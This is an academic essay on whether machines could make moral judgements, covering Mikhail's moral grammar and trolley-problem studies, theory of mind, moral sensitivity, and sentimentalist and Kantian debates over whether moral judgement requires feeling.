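Anyone who speaks English can hear that "the cat sat mat the on" is wrong, though few of us could state the rule it breaks. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained this by supposing that speakers have a grammar in their heads, a system of rules that they follow without being aware of it. Demont, in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, describes Mikhail's project as an account of moral and legal intuitions along the same lines. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, suggests that we are all intuitive lawyers, who hear a story, unconsciously convert it into a structured description of an act, and apply legal rules to that description. (He also thinks that this ability is innate, but the account could be right about how adults judge even if they learned to do it.)

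His main test is a pair of trolley problems. In Bystander, a runaway trolley is about to kill five men, and someone can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man instead. In Footbridge, there is no side track, but someone can throw a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and his body will stop it. Five men live and one dies in both stories, yet most people allow the first act and condemn the second.

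On Mikhail's account, a listener converts each story in five steps:

1. Temporal structure: she puts the events in order.
2. Causal structure: she works out which events cause which. The story may say only that someone throws a switch, and she has to fill in that the switch turns the trolley and that the trolley then hits the man.
3. Moral structure: she marks the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
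4. Intentional structure: she sorts the events into the agent's end, the means to that end, and side effects. Here she presumes good intentions, so unless she has evidence to the contrary, she takes the good effect to be what the agent is aiming at.
5. Deontic structure: she redescribes the events in terms of what people may and may not do. Harmful contact without consent becomes battery, and causing a death becomes homicide.

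Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, drew the results as diagrams with a time beside each event, and the table below gives the same information. Time 0 is when the agent throws the switch or throws the man, and m, n, o and p are intervals of unspecified length.

| Story | Time | Event | Legal description | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 0 | Throwing the switch | | Means |
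| | n | The trolley turns | | Means |
| | n | The five are safe | | End |
| | n + o | The trolley hits the one man | Battery | Side effect |
| | n + o + p | He dies | Homicide | Side effect |
| Footbridge | −m | Touching the man | Battery | Means |
| | 0 | Throwing him | Battery | Means |
| | n | The trolley hits him | Battery | Means |
| | n + o | The five are safe | | End |
| | n + p | He dies | Homicide | Side effect |

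In Bystander the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns. It hasn't reached the other man yet, so hitting him can't be how the agent saves them. In Footbridge the five aren't safe until the trolley has hit the man.

The listener now needs some rules. Mikhail relies mainly on a prohibition of intentional battery, together with the principle of double effect, an old idea in Catholic moral theology and the laws of war. This principle says that an act we would otherwise prohibit is permissible if it meets four conditions:

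- The agent doesn't intend the prohibited act itself, either as an end or as a means.
- The agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
- No morally better alternative is available.

Throwing the switch leads to a battery and a homicide, so it needs an excuse. It is excused because both are side effects, five lives outweigh one, and the only alternative is to let the five die. Throwing the man saves just as many people, but it involves three wrongs that are not side effects, all committed before anyone is safe.

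The man's death is a side effect in both stories. His body stops the trolley, and would stop it just as well if he survived. A machine that prohibited only intentional killing would therefore allow the agent to throw him, which is why Mikhail needs the rule against battery.

That rule is less simple than it looks. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) uses an American legal definition to divide harmful battery into five elements: a voluntary act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact that results from the act, no consent, and no privilege (a legal justification, such as self-defence). The punch in the street has all five. It wouldn't be battery if the two men were boxing, because there would be consent, or if the man who threw it was defending himself, because there would be privilege. Mikhail had earlier used a legal scholar's shorter definition, but he later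 realized that it didn't mention harm or make clear that failing to act can't be battery. An engineer who tells a machine not to hurt people probably leaves out even more of the definition.

### How people judge the trolley cases

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues put the two cases to visitors to a website. They compared the first answers of 2,646 people and found that 89 per cent thought it permissible for a passenger, Denise, to turn the train onto the side track, while only 11 per cent thought it permissible for a man, Frank, to push a heavy man off the bridge. Elsewhere, Mikhail reports that 90 per cent of a diverse group allowed the diversion, while 92 per cent condemned a surgeon who kills one patient and uses his organs to save others.

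These answers fit the theory, but Frank's act differs from Denise's in other ways. He touches his victim, and he creates a new threat, while she redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a more closely matched pair of cases, in which Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train round a loop of side track and back towards the five. A heavy man stands on Ned's loop, and his body will slow the train enough for the five to escape. On Oscar's loop, a man stands in front of a heavy object that will slow the train. Hitting the man is Ned's means of saving the five, but only a side effect of Oscar's act. Among 2,612 people, 56 per cent of those who judged Ned's act thought it permissible, compared with 72 per cent of those who judged Oscar's.

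The 16-point gap is good evidence that people respond to the difference between a means and a side effect. But it is much smaller than the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank, and more than half the participants let Ned do something that Mikhail's rules forbid. Something else must be making Frank look so bad.

*Pushing moral buttons* (Greene, 2009) proposes that people's verdicts depend partly on "personal force", which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that strikes the victim. Greene and his colleagues found that this matters only when the agent intends the harm. *Moral Tribes* (Greene, 2013) reports that 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the bridge, while 63 per cent approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Mikhail's rules treat these acts alike. A designer who wanted the machine to predict human verdicts would have to include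 personal force, but one who wanted it to judge well might leave it out.

The designer couldn't learn any of this just by asking people for their principles. Most of Hauser's participants failed to give a justification that could account for their own verdicts, and one of Mikhail's wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

Most of the conversion would be easy for the untrained machine. It can put events in order, trace their causes, and work out which of them an agent was relying on. The third step involves a moral belief, because the listener marks death as bad. The prohibition of battery and the principle of double effect are also moral beliefs. The machine could use these beliefs to predict that we will condemn Frank, without condemning him itself. Some utilitarians think that Frank ought to push, and a survey can't show that they are wrong.

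### Sugar and poison

The agents in trolley stories know exactly what will happen, but people in ordinary life are often mistaken. When they are, the machine must track what they believe as well as what is true. This requires theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want, intend and feel.

Liane Young, Fiery Cushman, Marc Hauser and Rebecca Saxe (2007) tested how moral judgement depends on what a person believes, using stories that vary the person's belief and the outcome separately. In one story, Grace is visiting a chemical plant and puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and Grace's belief about which it is can be true or false, so the story has four versions. If she thinks the poison is sugar, she kills her friend by accident. If she thinks the sugar is poison, her friend is unharmed, but Grace has attempted murder.

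Participants read such stories in a brain scanner and judged what the characters did. They condemned people who believed they were causing harm, even when nobody was harmed. An area above and behind the right ear, which is active when people think about other people's beliefs, responded most strongly to these failed attempts. A machine that judged actions only by their outcomes would not object to the attempted murder, and would condemn the accident as harshly as a deliberate poisoning.

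Young children make a similar mistake. Melanie Killen and colleagues (2011) told 162 children, aged three and a half, five and a half or seven and a half, about a child who throws away a bag without knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. The children also took a standard test of whether they understood that people can have false beliefs. Those who failed it were more likely to think that the child in the story had meant harm. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed were also more willing to punish the child for the accident. These results are what we would expect if theory of mind made the difference, but they don't prove it, because children who pass such tests also tend to be more mature in other ways.

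Adults who understand that people can hold false beliefs still disagree about how much a false belief excuses. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked 322 people in ten societies to judge deliberate and accidental wrongs, from theft to poisoning a community's water supply. Intentions made some difference everywhere, but far more in Los Angeles than in some of the small-scale societies. Among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia, people rated poisoning the water as extremely bad whether or not the culprit had meant to do it. They may have understood that it was an accident but thought that anyone who handles poison near drinking water has a duty to be careful.

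Theory of mind therefore provides a fact, that Grace thought the powder was sugar. Whether this excuses her completely depends on whether she ought to have read the label, which is a moral question. The machine can usually get the fact for itself, since it knows psychology and can infer what Grace believed from what she saw. We don't have to give it theory of mind as a separate building block. But a thinker who had none could at best judge events good or bad, as we might call an earthquake bad, and would have no way to distinguish murder from bad luck. (Autistic people, some of whom find it hard to read other minds, are an important test of how much of this ability a moral judge needs.)

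### Knowing about other minds and counting them

Schein and Gray's template of harm involves two minds, the agent's and the victim's. Someone who saw no mind in a man being kicked would see only damage to an object, as if the attacker had kicked a vending machine. But recognizing the man's mind isn't enough to make someone give weight to his interests. A con artist has to understand other minds very well to know which widow is lonely and what she would like to hear, and he uses that understanding to take her savings.

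Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offer a way to state the difference exactly. They describe a moral theory as a set of weights that an agent gives to other people's welfare when choosing or judging. With only two people, a simplified version would be

U = R₁ + αR₂,

where R₁ is the agent's own welfare, R₂ is the other person's, α is the weight, and U is the total that the agent tries to make as large as possible. Suppose the punch is worth 1 to the attacker and −10 to his victim. If α is 0.05, the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and he throws the punch. If α is 0.2, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and he keeps his hands in his pockets.

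An observer can also infer α from what someone does. If the attacker knew what the punch would do and threw it anyway, his α was probably below 0.1. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that children infer the moral theories of the adults around them in this way, though from messier evidence. The untrained machine could do the same, and might end up with a good estimate of how much people in the city care about each other. Its own α could still be zero. In fact, the equation doesn't yet apply to it, because it isn't trying to maximize any total.

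In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, learners adopt the values of people they already value, and adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. A machine that valued nobody couldn't start this process, however much it learned about people. The researchers say that the capacity and inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare are part of the universal core of human morality, and that nobody has to infer them.

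Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reason alone can take us further than this. He starts from the question, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If a man stood on your sore foot, you would resent it as well as dislike it, because you would think your pain gave him a reason to move. But you are only one person among others who are equally real, so if your pain gives him a reason, you must admit that his pain gives you one too.

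This is a serious argument against the attacker, who presumably thinks that other people have reasons not to hit him. He could escape it only by denying that his pain matters to anyone but himself, which few people believe about their own pain. The argument is weaker against the untrained machine, which has no sore foot and has never resented anything. It can agree that people are equally real and conclude that either everyone's pain provides reasons or nobody's does. To rule out the second possibility, it needs to accept that at least one being's pain is a reason for others to act.

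Even then it would have to decide who else counts. The attacker and a dog can both suffer, but many people who accept this give the dog's suffering less weight than a person's. They can disagree with someone who gives it equal weight while agreeing about what the dog experiences.

### Noticing what matters

GenEth relied on an ethicist to recognize that the trip to hospital mattered. Mikhail's listener gets similar help, because the storyteller mentions the trolley, the switch and the men on the track but leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather. The untrained machine in the street gets no such help, so it needs the ability to notice what matters before it can reason about it. Philosophers call this ability moral sensitivity.

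Lawrence Blum's *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991) describes John and Joan sitting on a crowded underground train, with a woman standing in front of them holding two heavy shopping bags. John sees the woman, but Joan sees that she is uncomfortable. John could have the same principles as Joan, and might get up at once if someone pointed out the woman's discomfort. He doesn't apply his principles because he hasn't noticed it. Mikhail's grammar wouldn't help him either, since nobody has committed battery or homicide.

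The problem is partly a general one for artificial intelligence. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to get its spare battery out of a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that considers all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while this robot is proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

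We have assumed that the untrained machine has general intelligence, so it must have some way round this. Given a goal, it can pick out what bears on the goal without going through everything else. Even a narrow program can do this in its own area. Misselhorn points out that a chess program picks out the information relevant to chess, processes it and makes decisions, and that this doesn't make it a moral agent. The positions of the pieces are relevant and their carved faces aren't, because only the positions affect who wins. As with Moor's chess computer, the comparison fails because the untrained machine has no equivalent of winning, so it can't tell whether the woman's tired arms are relevant.

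Joris Graff argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) that machines are unlikely ever to be fully sensitive in this way. He draws on philosophers influenced by Aristotle, such as John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who see moral sensitivity as a practical skill that nobody can write down as rules. Engineers can program a machine with moral rules or train it on examples, but Graff thinks both methods fall short. He objects to rules much as the particularists do, because nobody could list in advance everything that might matter.

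Examples have a different weakness. Any finite set of them fits many patterns. A child who hears "don't hit your sister" normally understands that she shouldn't bite her sister or hit her brother either, but that she may hit a ball. Yet the example also fits a pattern that covers only sisters, or only hitting. According to Graff, children generalize correctly because they share what Wittgenstein called a "form of life", the common background of human needs, reactions and activities. A machine doesn't share this background, so it may learn every example and still generalize in a way that would horrify its teachers.

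How much sensitivity a machine needs depends partly on which moral theory is true. Groff and Symons (2023) argue that Aristotle's idea of full moral virtue can't be turned into an algorithm in any straightforward way, and they use it to illustrate how different moral theories presuppose different kinds of agent. For a simple utilitarian, only changes in happiness matter. A machine built on that theory would still have to detect those changes, but it could be told in advance what to look for. Graff himself allows that machines might manage in restricted areas of public morality, where less sensitivity is needed.

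The best answer to Graff is that sharing a form of life may be only one way to learn how people generalize. An anthropologist who moves to a distant village doesn't at first know which jokes are insults, but after a few years she can tell, usually even when a joke is new to her. A machine could have far more evidence than she does about what people notice, resent and forgive, and could learn from it that biting is like hitting and that heavy bags make arms ache. Graff is right that no finite set of examples logically excludes the wrong patterns, but this is equally true of the examples children learn from. Learning therefore depends on whether the learner tends to favour the right patterns, and a machine's lack of a human upbringing doesn't show that it won't.

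Graff could reply that the anthropologist shares a lot with the villagers, since she too gets hungry, embarrassed and tired. This is a fair point about how she learns, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to learn. A harder problem for the machine is that the most sensitive people sometimes notice what everyone around them has missed. When Jeremy Bentham asked in 1789 whether animals can suffer, a machine that had learned only what his contemporaries found relevant would have ignored the question. To do better, it would have to look for suffering even when other people weren't, and it would do that only if suffering mattered to it in some way.

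People usually look without deciding to. A cry makes us turn round before we have thought about it, and the sight of a broken jaw is unpleasant. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* connects moral sensitivity with bodily processes, including hormones, felt emotion and interoception (the sense of what is going on inside one's own body), and considers whether engineers could emulate them. If Joan notices the woman because she feels a twinge of discomfort, a machine might need something that serves the same function, though it is less obvious that the machine would have to feel it.

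## Does moral judgement require the capacity to feel?

Joan noticed the woman with the shopping bags because the woman's discomfort made Joan slightly uncomfortable too. The untrained machine has never been uncomfortable, and many philosophers think this alone would stop it from judging that a punch was wrong, though not all for the same reason.

Some think that feelings are part of moral judgements, so that condemning a punch partly consists in feeling something about it, or being disposed to. Others think that we need feelings to acquire moral concepts but can then use those concepts without feeling anything, as a person who goes blind can still think about red. A weaker claim is that feelings help, for instance by making us notice things and act quickly. Hardly anyone denies this about human beings, but it doesn't show that moral judgement requires feeling, because another kind of thinker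 might manage without that help.

The word "feeling" is also ambiguous. When a hiker sees a snake, fear makes her stop, stare at it, forget about lunch and get ready to run. The fear also feels unpleasant. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes emotion by the first kind of effect, as a way for the brain to combine a lot of information and redirect attention, memory, motivation and readiness to act all at once. A machine might have a state that did all this and yet experience nothing. (The four numbers in Balkenius and colleagues' robot are a crude attempt at such a state.) So even if moral judgement needs a state that has these effects, it might not need phenomenal consciousness.

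### Sentiments, from Hume to Nichols

Hume asks us to examine a wilful murder from every side. We will find motives, intentions and a death, he says, but we won't find the vice until we look inside ourselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. His argument is roughly this:

- Reason discovers only facts and logical relations.
- The wrongness of the murder is neither of these.
- Therefore we detect wrongness by feeling, not by reason.

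A naturalist like Jackson would reject the second premise, since he thinks wrongness is a fact, though a complicated one. But Hume's other argument doesn't depend on that premise. He says that moral judgements move us to act and reason alone never does, so moral judgements can't come from reason alone and need what he calls a passion.

This second argument assumes motivational internalism, and it doesn't establish that the passion has to be felt. Hume himself says that some passions, such as kindness to children, can be so calm that we know them more by their effects than by any sensation. For example, a father who gets up at night to feed his baby may be acting from kindness even if he feels only sleepy.

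Later sentimentalists disagree about how feelings and moral judgements are related. *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* (Kauppinen, 2022) distinguishes the views that moral judgements are caused by emotions, are about emotions, or partly consist of them. Which view is right matters a great deal for whether an untrained machine could make moral judgements.

On one version of the view that moral judgements are about emotions, saying that the punch was wrong means that normal people would disapprove of it if they were well informed and impartial. Kauppinen compares this to saying that canaries are yellow, which is true because of how they look to people with normal sight in daylight. A colour-blind person can use an instrument to find out which birds are yellow, and the untrained machine could likewise predict what people would disapprove of. If this view is right, the machine could judge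 right and wrong without feeling anything, even though right and wrong would depend entirely on human feelings.

One objection to this view is that torturing children would still be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. Many sentimentalists therefore say that an act is wrong if disapproval of it is fitting, whether or not people in fact disapprove. A machine would then have to know which reactions an act deserves, not just predict how people will react. It still might not have to share those reactions. A mother can agree that her daughter was right to be furious with a friend without being furious herself.

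If moral judgements consist of emotions, it is harder for a machine to make them. A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that someone who calls torture wrong is expressing an attitude rather than stating a fact, much as if she had booed. A machine with no attitudes would have nothing to express. But Peter Geach pointed out that we also use "wrong" when we aren't condemning anything. Someone who says "if paying taxes is wrong, I have done wrong" hasn't condemned paying taxes. Allan Gibbard's more careful version of Ayer's view holds that to think an act wrong is, roughly, to accept norms that make guilt and anger appropriate responses to it, which is not the same as feeling those emotions.

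Jesse Prinz gives feeling a larger role in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He thinks that our moral concepts are made up of sentiments, which are standing dispositions to feel emotions. If I have a sentiment against stealing, I tend to feel guilty when I steal and angry when you do. The consequence for the machine is easy to set out:

- To judge that an act is wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it.
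- A sentiment is a disposition to feel certain emotions.
- A being that can't feel emotions has no such dispositions.
- Therefore it can't judge that any act is wrong.

Prinz holds that a sentiment is only a disposition to feel, so he can allow that a tired magistrate, hearing her tenth assault case of the morning, judges the assault to be wrong while feeling nothing about it. He is also a relativist and thinks that what is wrong for a person depends on her sentiments or her culture's. On this view, since the machine has no sentiments, nothing is wrong relative to it, and it isn't overlooking a fact that everyone else can see.

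The argument depends mostly on its first premise. To see the case for it, imagine a woman who says that stealing is wrong but steals cheerfully and doesn't mind when other people do. We would doubt that she means it. Now imagine a second woman who also says that stealing is wrong. She returns lost wallets, stops her children from taking sweets, reports a thief to the police, and changes her mind about him when she learns that his family was starving, all without any emotion. It would be strange to say that she has no opinion about stealing. We seem to have doubted the first woman because of everything she did, not just her lack of guilt.

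Shaun Nichols, in *Sentimental Rules* (2004), doesn't think moral judgements are made of feelings. He thinks that people need both a set of rules against harming others and an emotional response to suffering that backs the rules up. His argument starts from the fact that we treat moral rules differently from rules of etiquette:

- People regard moral rules as more serious than ordinary etiquette, and as binding even if someone in authority suspends them.
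- Rules against acts that upset us tend to get this special status, while similar rules without emotional backing don't.
- Therefore emotion is what gives moral rules their special status.

Nichols tested the role of feeling in moral judgement with a rule that isn't about harm. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They tended to think this was wrong even if the host had said beforehand that spitting was fine, and people who were easily disgusted were less willing to accept the host's permission. Disgust seems to have made a rule of manners more like a moral rule. Nichols also thinks feelings help explain which rules last. As Kauppinen mentions, norms that match reactions like sympathy and disgust may be more likely to survive.

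This is good evidence about people, but the machine could instead tell moral rules from etiquette by asking what each rule is for. A host can make it acceptable to eat with your fingers, since the rule against it depends on what people at the table expect. The rule against punching people exists because punches hurt, which the host can't change. This test also sensibly classes the guest's spitting as a breach of etiquette, since it harmed nobody, whereas the disgusted participants arguably took their own reaction too seriously.

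### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray its friends, but it would never feel empathy or remorse. She thinks that today's algorithms resemble zombies in some of the things they do, and that neither can be moral agents. One of her arguments is about understanding:

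- To act for moral reasons, an agent must understand what it means to hurt someone.
- Nobody can understand this without knowing from experience what pain is like.
- Zombies and algorithms have no experiences.
- Therefore they can't act for moral reasons.

Her other argument is about valuing:

- To act for moral reasons, an agent must value something.
- Beings that can't feel can't value anything.
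- Zombies and algorithms can't feel.
- Therefore they can't act for moral reasons.

For Véliz, an agent needs only some idea of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can want to relieve the pain of a woman in labour. Having some idea of pleasure and pain lets us use our own feelings as an "internal moral lab", in which we imagine injuring somebody, flinch at the thought, and decide not to. If Véliz is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents are the same thing, because nothing could identify moral problems and respond to them properly without being able to feel.

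Véliz illustrates the argument about understanding with a woman who asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back. Véliz finds it unclear whether we should say that it responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She also thinks that if a robot offers to carry somebody's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms merely trigger an instruction and are not a reason for the robot.

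This fairly describes a robot that offers to carry anything over five kilos, but it is less convincing about the zombie, which behaves exactly as we would. If the woman explained that she had a wooden foot and was only joking, the zombie might stay where it was. It would also stay if its weight was the only thing keeping her from falling under a train. It responds to her pain and to whatever else matters in the situation, as a considerate person would. Véliz replies that nothing moves the zombie, because it feels no desire, fear or hope. But something makes it lift its foot, and Hume's account of calm passions suggests that we shouldn't assume every motive is felt.

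Véliz considers the objection that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. She replies that we may never build a machine that behaves this way, because a machine that follows rules will go wrong in some cases. A rule against making people cry, for example, fails when children need to be vaccinated. This is the particularists' objection again, and it has little to do with feeling. Her more important worry is that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't establish whether a machine has made a moral judgement.

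The argument about valuing is harder to answer. Véliz says that an unfeeling machine's "values" would only be items on a list, with numbers for their importance. A chess program ranks its moves this way, and few people think that it minds losing. If nothing can matter to a being that doesn't feel, the machine might score the victim's pain at −10 without thinking that the pain is bad. But this argument assumes that valuing requires feeling, and the comparison with a chess program doesn't prove that, because a chess program lacks much more than feelings.

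### Is "wrong" like "red"?

Semler discusses an argument by the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, from 2016, that concerns moral concepts rather than motives. We can summarize it like this:

- To grasp the concept of moral wrongness, a thinker must know when certain emotions, such as guilt and anger, are appropriate.
- Nobody can master this without experiencing moral emotions.
- Robots don't experience them.
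- Therefore robots can't fully grasp what "wrong" means.

Rodogno supports the second premise by comparing "wrong" with "red". A blind woman with a device that told her the light frequency of everything she touched could sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno thinks she could not grasp why some colours seem cheerful and others calm, because that depends on what the colours look like.

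Semler answers that this standard for having a concept is too strict. It would be odd to say that the blind woman lacks the concept of red just because she can't draw some inferences about it, and most people who discuss Mary in her black-and-white room assume that she can think about red before she sees it. The blind woman may also be able to draw those inferences. She could learn that blue calms people and why, and she might guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of blood and fire.

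Semler seems right that the woman has the concept, but Rodogno could still say that she depends on other people's eyes. Similarly, a man with no sense of humour might become very good at predicting which jokes will make an audience laugh without being able to find any of them funny himself. If being morally wrong were like being funny, the machine could predict our verdicts but would have none of its own.

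There is reason to think that moral judgement differs from judging whether something is funny. A joke that could never amuse anybody isn't funny, but slavery was wrong even in societies where most free people felt comfortable with it. Someone who shared that comfort could still notice that the excuses for slavery were bad, or that they would never accept the same treatment themselves. We can reach a moral conclusion by argument before we have any feelings to match, but it is much harder to argue someone into finding a joke funny.

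### Acting well without sympathy

Kant thought morality gets its authority from reason, so it binds every rational being, whatever that being feels. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a kind man who has lost all sympathy for other people because of his own troubles. The man helps someone anyway, purely because he thinks it is his duty, and Kant says his helping then has real moral worth for the first time.

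If this is right, a person can make a moral judgement and act on it without feeling sympathy at the time. It doesn't follow that someone who had never felt anything could do the same. Kant's man still feels his own sorrow and remembers what it is like to need help. He is a counterexample to the view that every moral judgement contains a sympathetic feeling, but not to Rodogno's and Véliz's view that moral thinkers need some experience to draw on.

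Railton goes further. He thinks people understand each other partly through empathy, by simulating what others are going through, but that an artificial system could run this simulation without "reliving the experience". It would need to be good at working out people's internal states from their behaviour. It would also need to give their goals intrinsic weight, which means counting them for their own sake and not just because ignoring them could get it into trouble. If it considered punching the man, it would count his wish not to be hit against the plan, even if nobody would ever find out.

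Railton compares this with translation. A system that translates François Villon's line about "les neiges d'antan" should prefer "the snows of yesteryear" to "the snows of previous years". Railton thinks it could do this without feeling nostalgia, because it can learn how people use the words. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether a system that chooses the phrase that suits the poem has also judged the line beautiful. We are asking the moral version of that question about the machine. Railton mostly asks how a machine could reliably detect and respond to what is ethically relevant, and he treats whether it would have human feelings as a separate question.

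Railton's account of how human beings judge gives feelings a larger role. He polls his students about two trolley cases in which the agent uses no muscular force on anyone. In one, you can stop the trolley by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die. In the other, you wave five workers off the track, but a sixth man sees you wave, moves in the same direction and is killed. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the students say you shouldn't beckon, but 70 to 90 per cent say you should wave. When he asks how they would feel on meeting the dead man's family, most expect guilt after waving and shame after beckoning. They also say they would trust a roommate less if he had beckoned.

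Railton suggests that we judge such cases by imagining how it would feel to do the act and what sort of person would do it. He admits that his polls are only suggestive, and Mikhail's distinction between means and side effects also separates the two cases. But even if Railton is right about his students, their imagined shame is evidence that beckoning is what an untrustworthy person would do. A machine could reach the same conclusion from what it knows about people's characters, without feeling shame.

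Railton's best real example of agents without feelings is corporations, among which he includes governments, universities and trade unions. Their goals can differ from those of the people in them. They make plans, sign contracts and hold themselves to norms, although they have no unified consciousness or emotions. He therefore thinks an artificial agent could do the same and work out fair terms of cooperation with us.

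As Semler points out, however, corporations contain conscious people. When a hospital stops a drug trial because the patients are suffering, the thought that their suffering matters comes from doctors and managers who have suffered themselves. Corporations show that a group can act on moral norms without having feelings of its own, but not that moral norms could exist if nobody had feelings. Cooperation also differs from moral judgement. A tobacco company may keep every contract it signs while giving no intrinsic weight to its customers' health. And someone who has nothing to offer and can't retaliate could easily be left out of a cooperative agreement, so how a machine treats him depends on whether it gives his goals weight even when he can neither help nor harm it.

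### Taking consciousness away, one capacity at a time

Semler's argument is more systematic than Railton's. She goes through the four capacities on her list, from action to moral understanding, and asks whether we could build each one into a robot that isn't conscious. She thinks that if we can build all four, her opponents must say what the robot still lacks.

To act, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything. Desire seems a harder case, but in Semler's example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she needn't feel any longing for it. Semler favours a popular theory on which a desire is whatever works with our beliefs to produce action, with no particular feeling involved.

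An opponent could say that Thea wants the marker because she wants to teach, and wants to teach because she finds it satisfying. Semler replies that Thea's desire to share her knowledge may also be unfelt, and that she doesn't yet feel satisfied when she reaches for the marker. This shows that a desire can be unfelt on a particular occasion. Whether a being could have desires if nothing had ever felt good or bad to it depends on which theory of desire is right. If a desire is just a state with a certain function, it could.

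We also seem able to grasp many concepts without the matching experience. We can know that sandpaper is rough without touching any, and a child can understand promises before anyone has broken one to her.

To respond to moral reasons, a robot must notice them, and Semler thinks it could learn of someone's pain from a description or from what is happening in their brain. Véliz objects that an agent can respond to a reason only if it feels moved by it. Semler accepts that this is usually true of humans, but not that it must be. We sometimes do the right thing even though our feelings pull us the other way. If we learned that a friend had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring the reasons. Feelings can also interfere with good behaviour. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might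 behave better than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

For the last capacity, understanding, Semler relies on Hills's list of abilities. Véliz would say that this list leaves out knowing what suffering is like. Semler replies that first-hand experience matters less than we think. Mel has been sad, but a friend with severe depression might resent being told that Mel therefore knows what depression is like. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand that being one matters morally. We have no idea how it feels to be an octopus in pain, yet we can see why it might be wrong to hurt one.

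These examples are persuasive about particular experiences, but everyone in them has felt something, as Semler admits. Véliz requires only a small amount of experience from which the rest of our understanding can grow, and someone who has been sad or burned her hand has that much. Semler calls her claim partly speculative because nobody has met a being that has moral understanding but no consciousness.

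### A concept of pain without the pain

Véliz's objection is most plausible for pain, so pain is a useful case for applying Semler's view to the untrained machine. Semler distinguishes a first-personal concept of pain, which comes from having felt it, from the third-personal one we use when we think about somebody else's. The machine has only the third-personal concept. It knows which nerves are involved, and that people scream, beg and take dangerous drugs to make pain stop. It knows that most people would rather stub a toe than pass a kidney stone, and it could probably estimate how much a broken jaw hurts better than most people could.

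Semler thinks a concept of pain is enough for an agent to know its obligations, but she includes in that concept the knowledge that causing pain is bad. We can't assume a machine has that knowledge, which leaves the question of whether feeling pain would supply it.

One argument that moral judgement requires the capacity to feel begins with pain. Someone with her hand on a hot stove doesn't need a moral theory to know that something bad is happening. McGinn's imaginary being starts in much the same way, by sorting her own states into good and bad. If the badness of pain lies in how it feels, a being that has felt pain has discovered that badness at first hand. The untrained machine would have to take our word for it, like Hills's Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend said so.

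The machine might have another explanation, that pain is bad because people want it to stop. It can fully understand this. But people want many things to stop, such as a neighbour's piano practice, and these wants don't all matter equally. The machine could rank them by strength, which would usually work, since people want kidney stones to stop much more than they want the piano to stop.

The explanation about wants works less well if we put a zombie next to the victim of the punch. Both scream, clutch their jaws and will do anything to make it stop. If pain is bad because of how it feels, only the man's injury is bad in this way. A machine that had only the explanation about wants would have no reason to help him first. We could tell it that the man feels pain and the zombie doesn't, and that this is the difference that matters. It could then apply what we said, but it would be relying on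 us for the central point.

This may be less damaging than it sounds. We couldn't tell the man from the zombie by looking at them either, and people rely on each other for many moral beliefs. Feeling pain, on its own, seems to teach people only that their own pain is bad. The man who threw the punch has been in pain plenty of times, but he didn't take the further step he needed, which was to recognise that other people's pain is bad too.

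A being that has never felt pain can have a concept of it that is good enough for most moral reasoning, but it may be unable to find out for itself that pain is bad. Facts alone probably couldn't give a machine its first moral belief. Feeling might, but we could also give the machine the belief directly, and it could then use that belief without ever having felt pain.

### Judging a punch and answering for one

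Véliz and Semler both write about moral agency, which they connect with responsibility. Véliz says we need to know who the moral agents are partly so that we know whom to hold accountable. She points out that locking a robot in a cell wouldn't punish it, because it doesn't value its freedom. Semler admits that her argument won't persuade philosophers such as P. F. Strawson, who explain responsibility in terms of emotions like resentment. But we can believe all this about responsibility and still think an unfeeling machine could see that a punch was wrong.

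*Are current AIs moral agents?* rejects Véliz's claim that moral agents must be sentient. It still denies that today's AI systems are moral agents, because they can't bear responsibility. *The heart of an AI* allows that a machine may make moral choices, but assumes that without emotions such as sympathy it can't develop a moral sense or make appropriate moral judgements.

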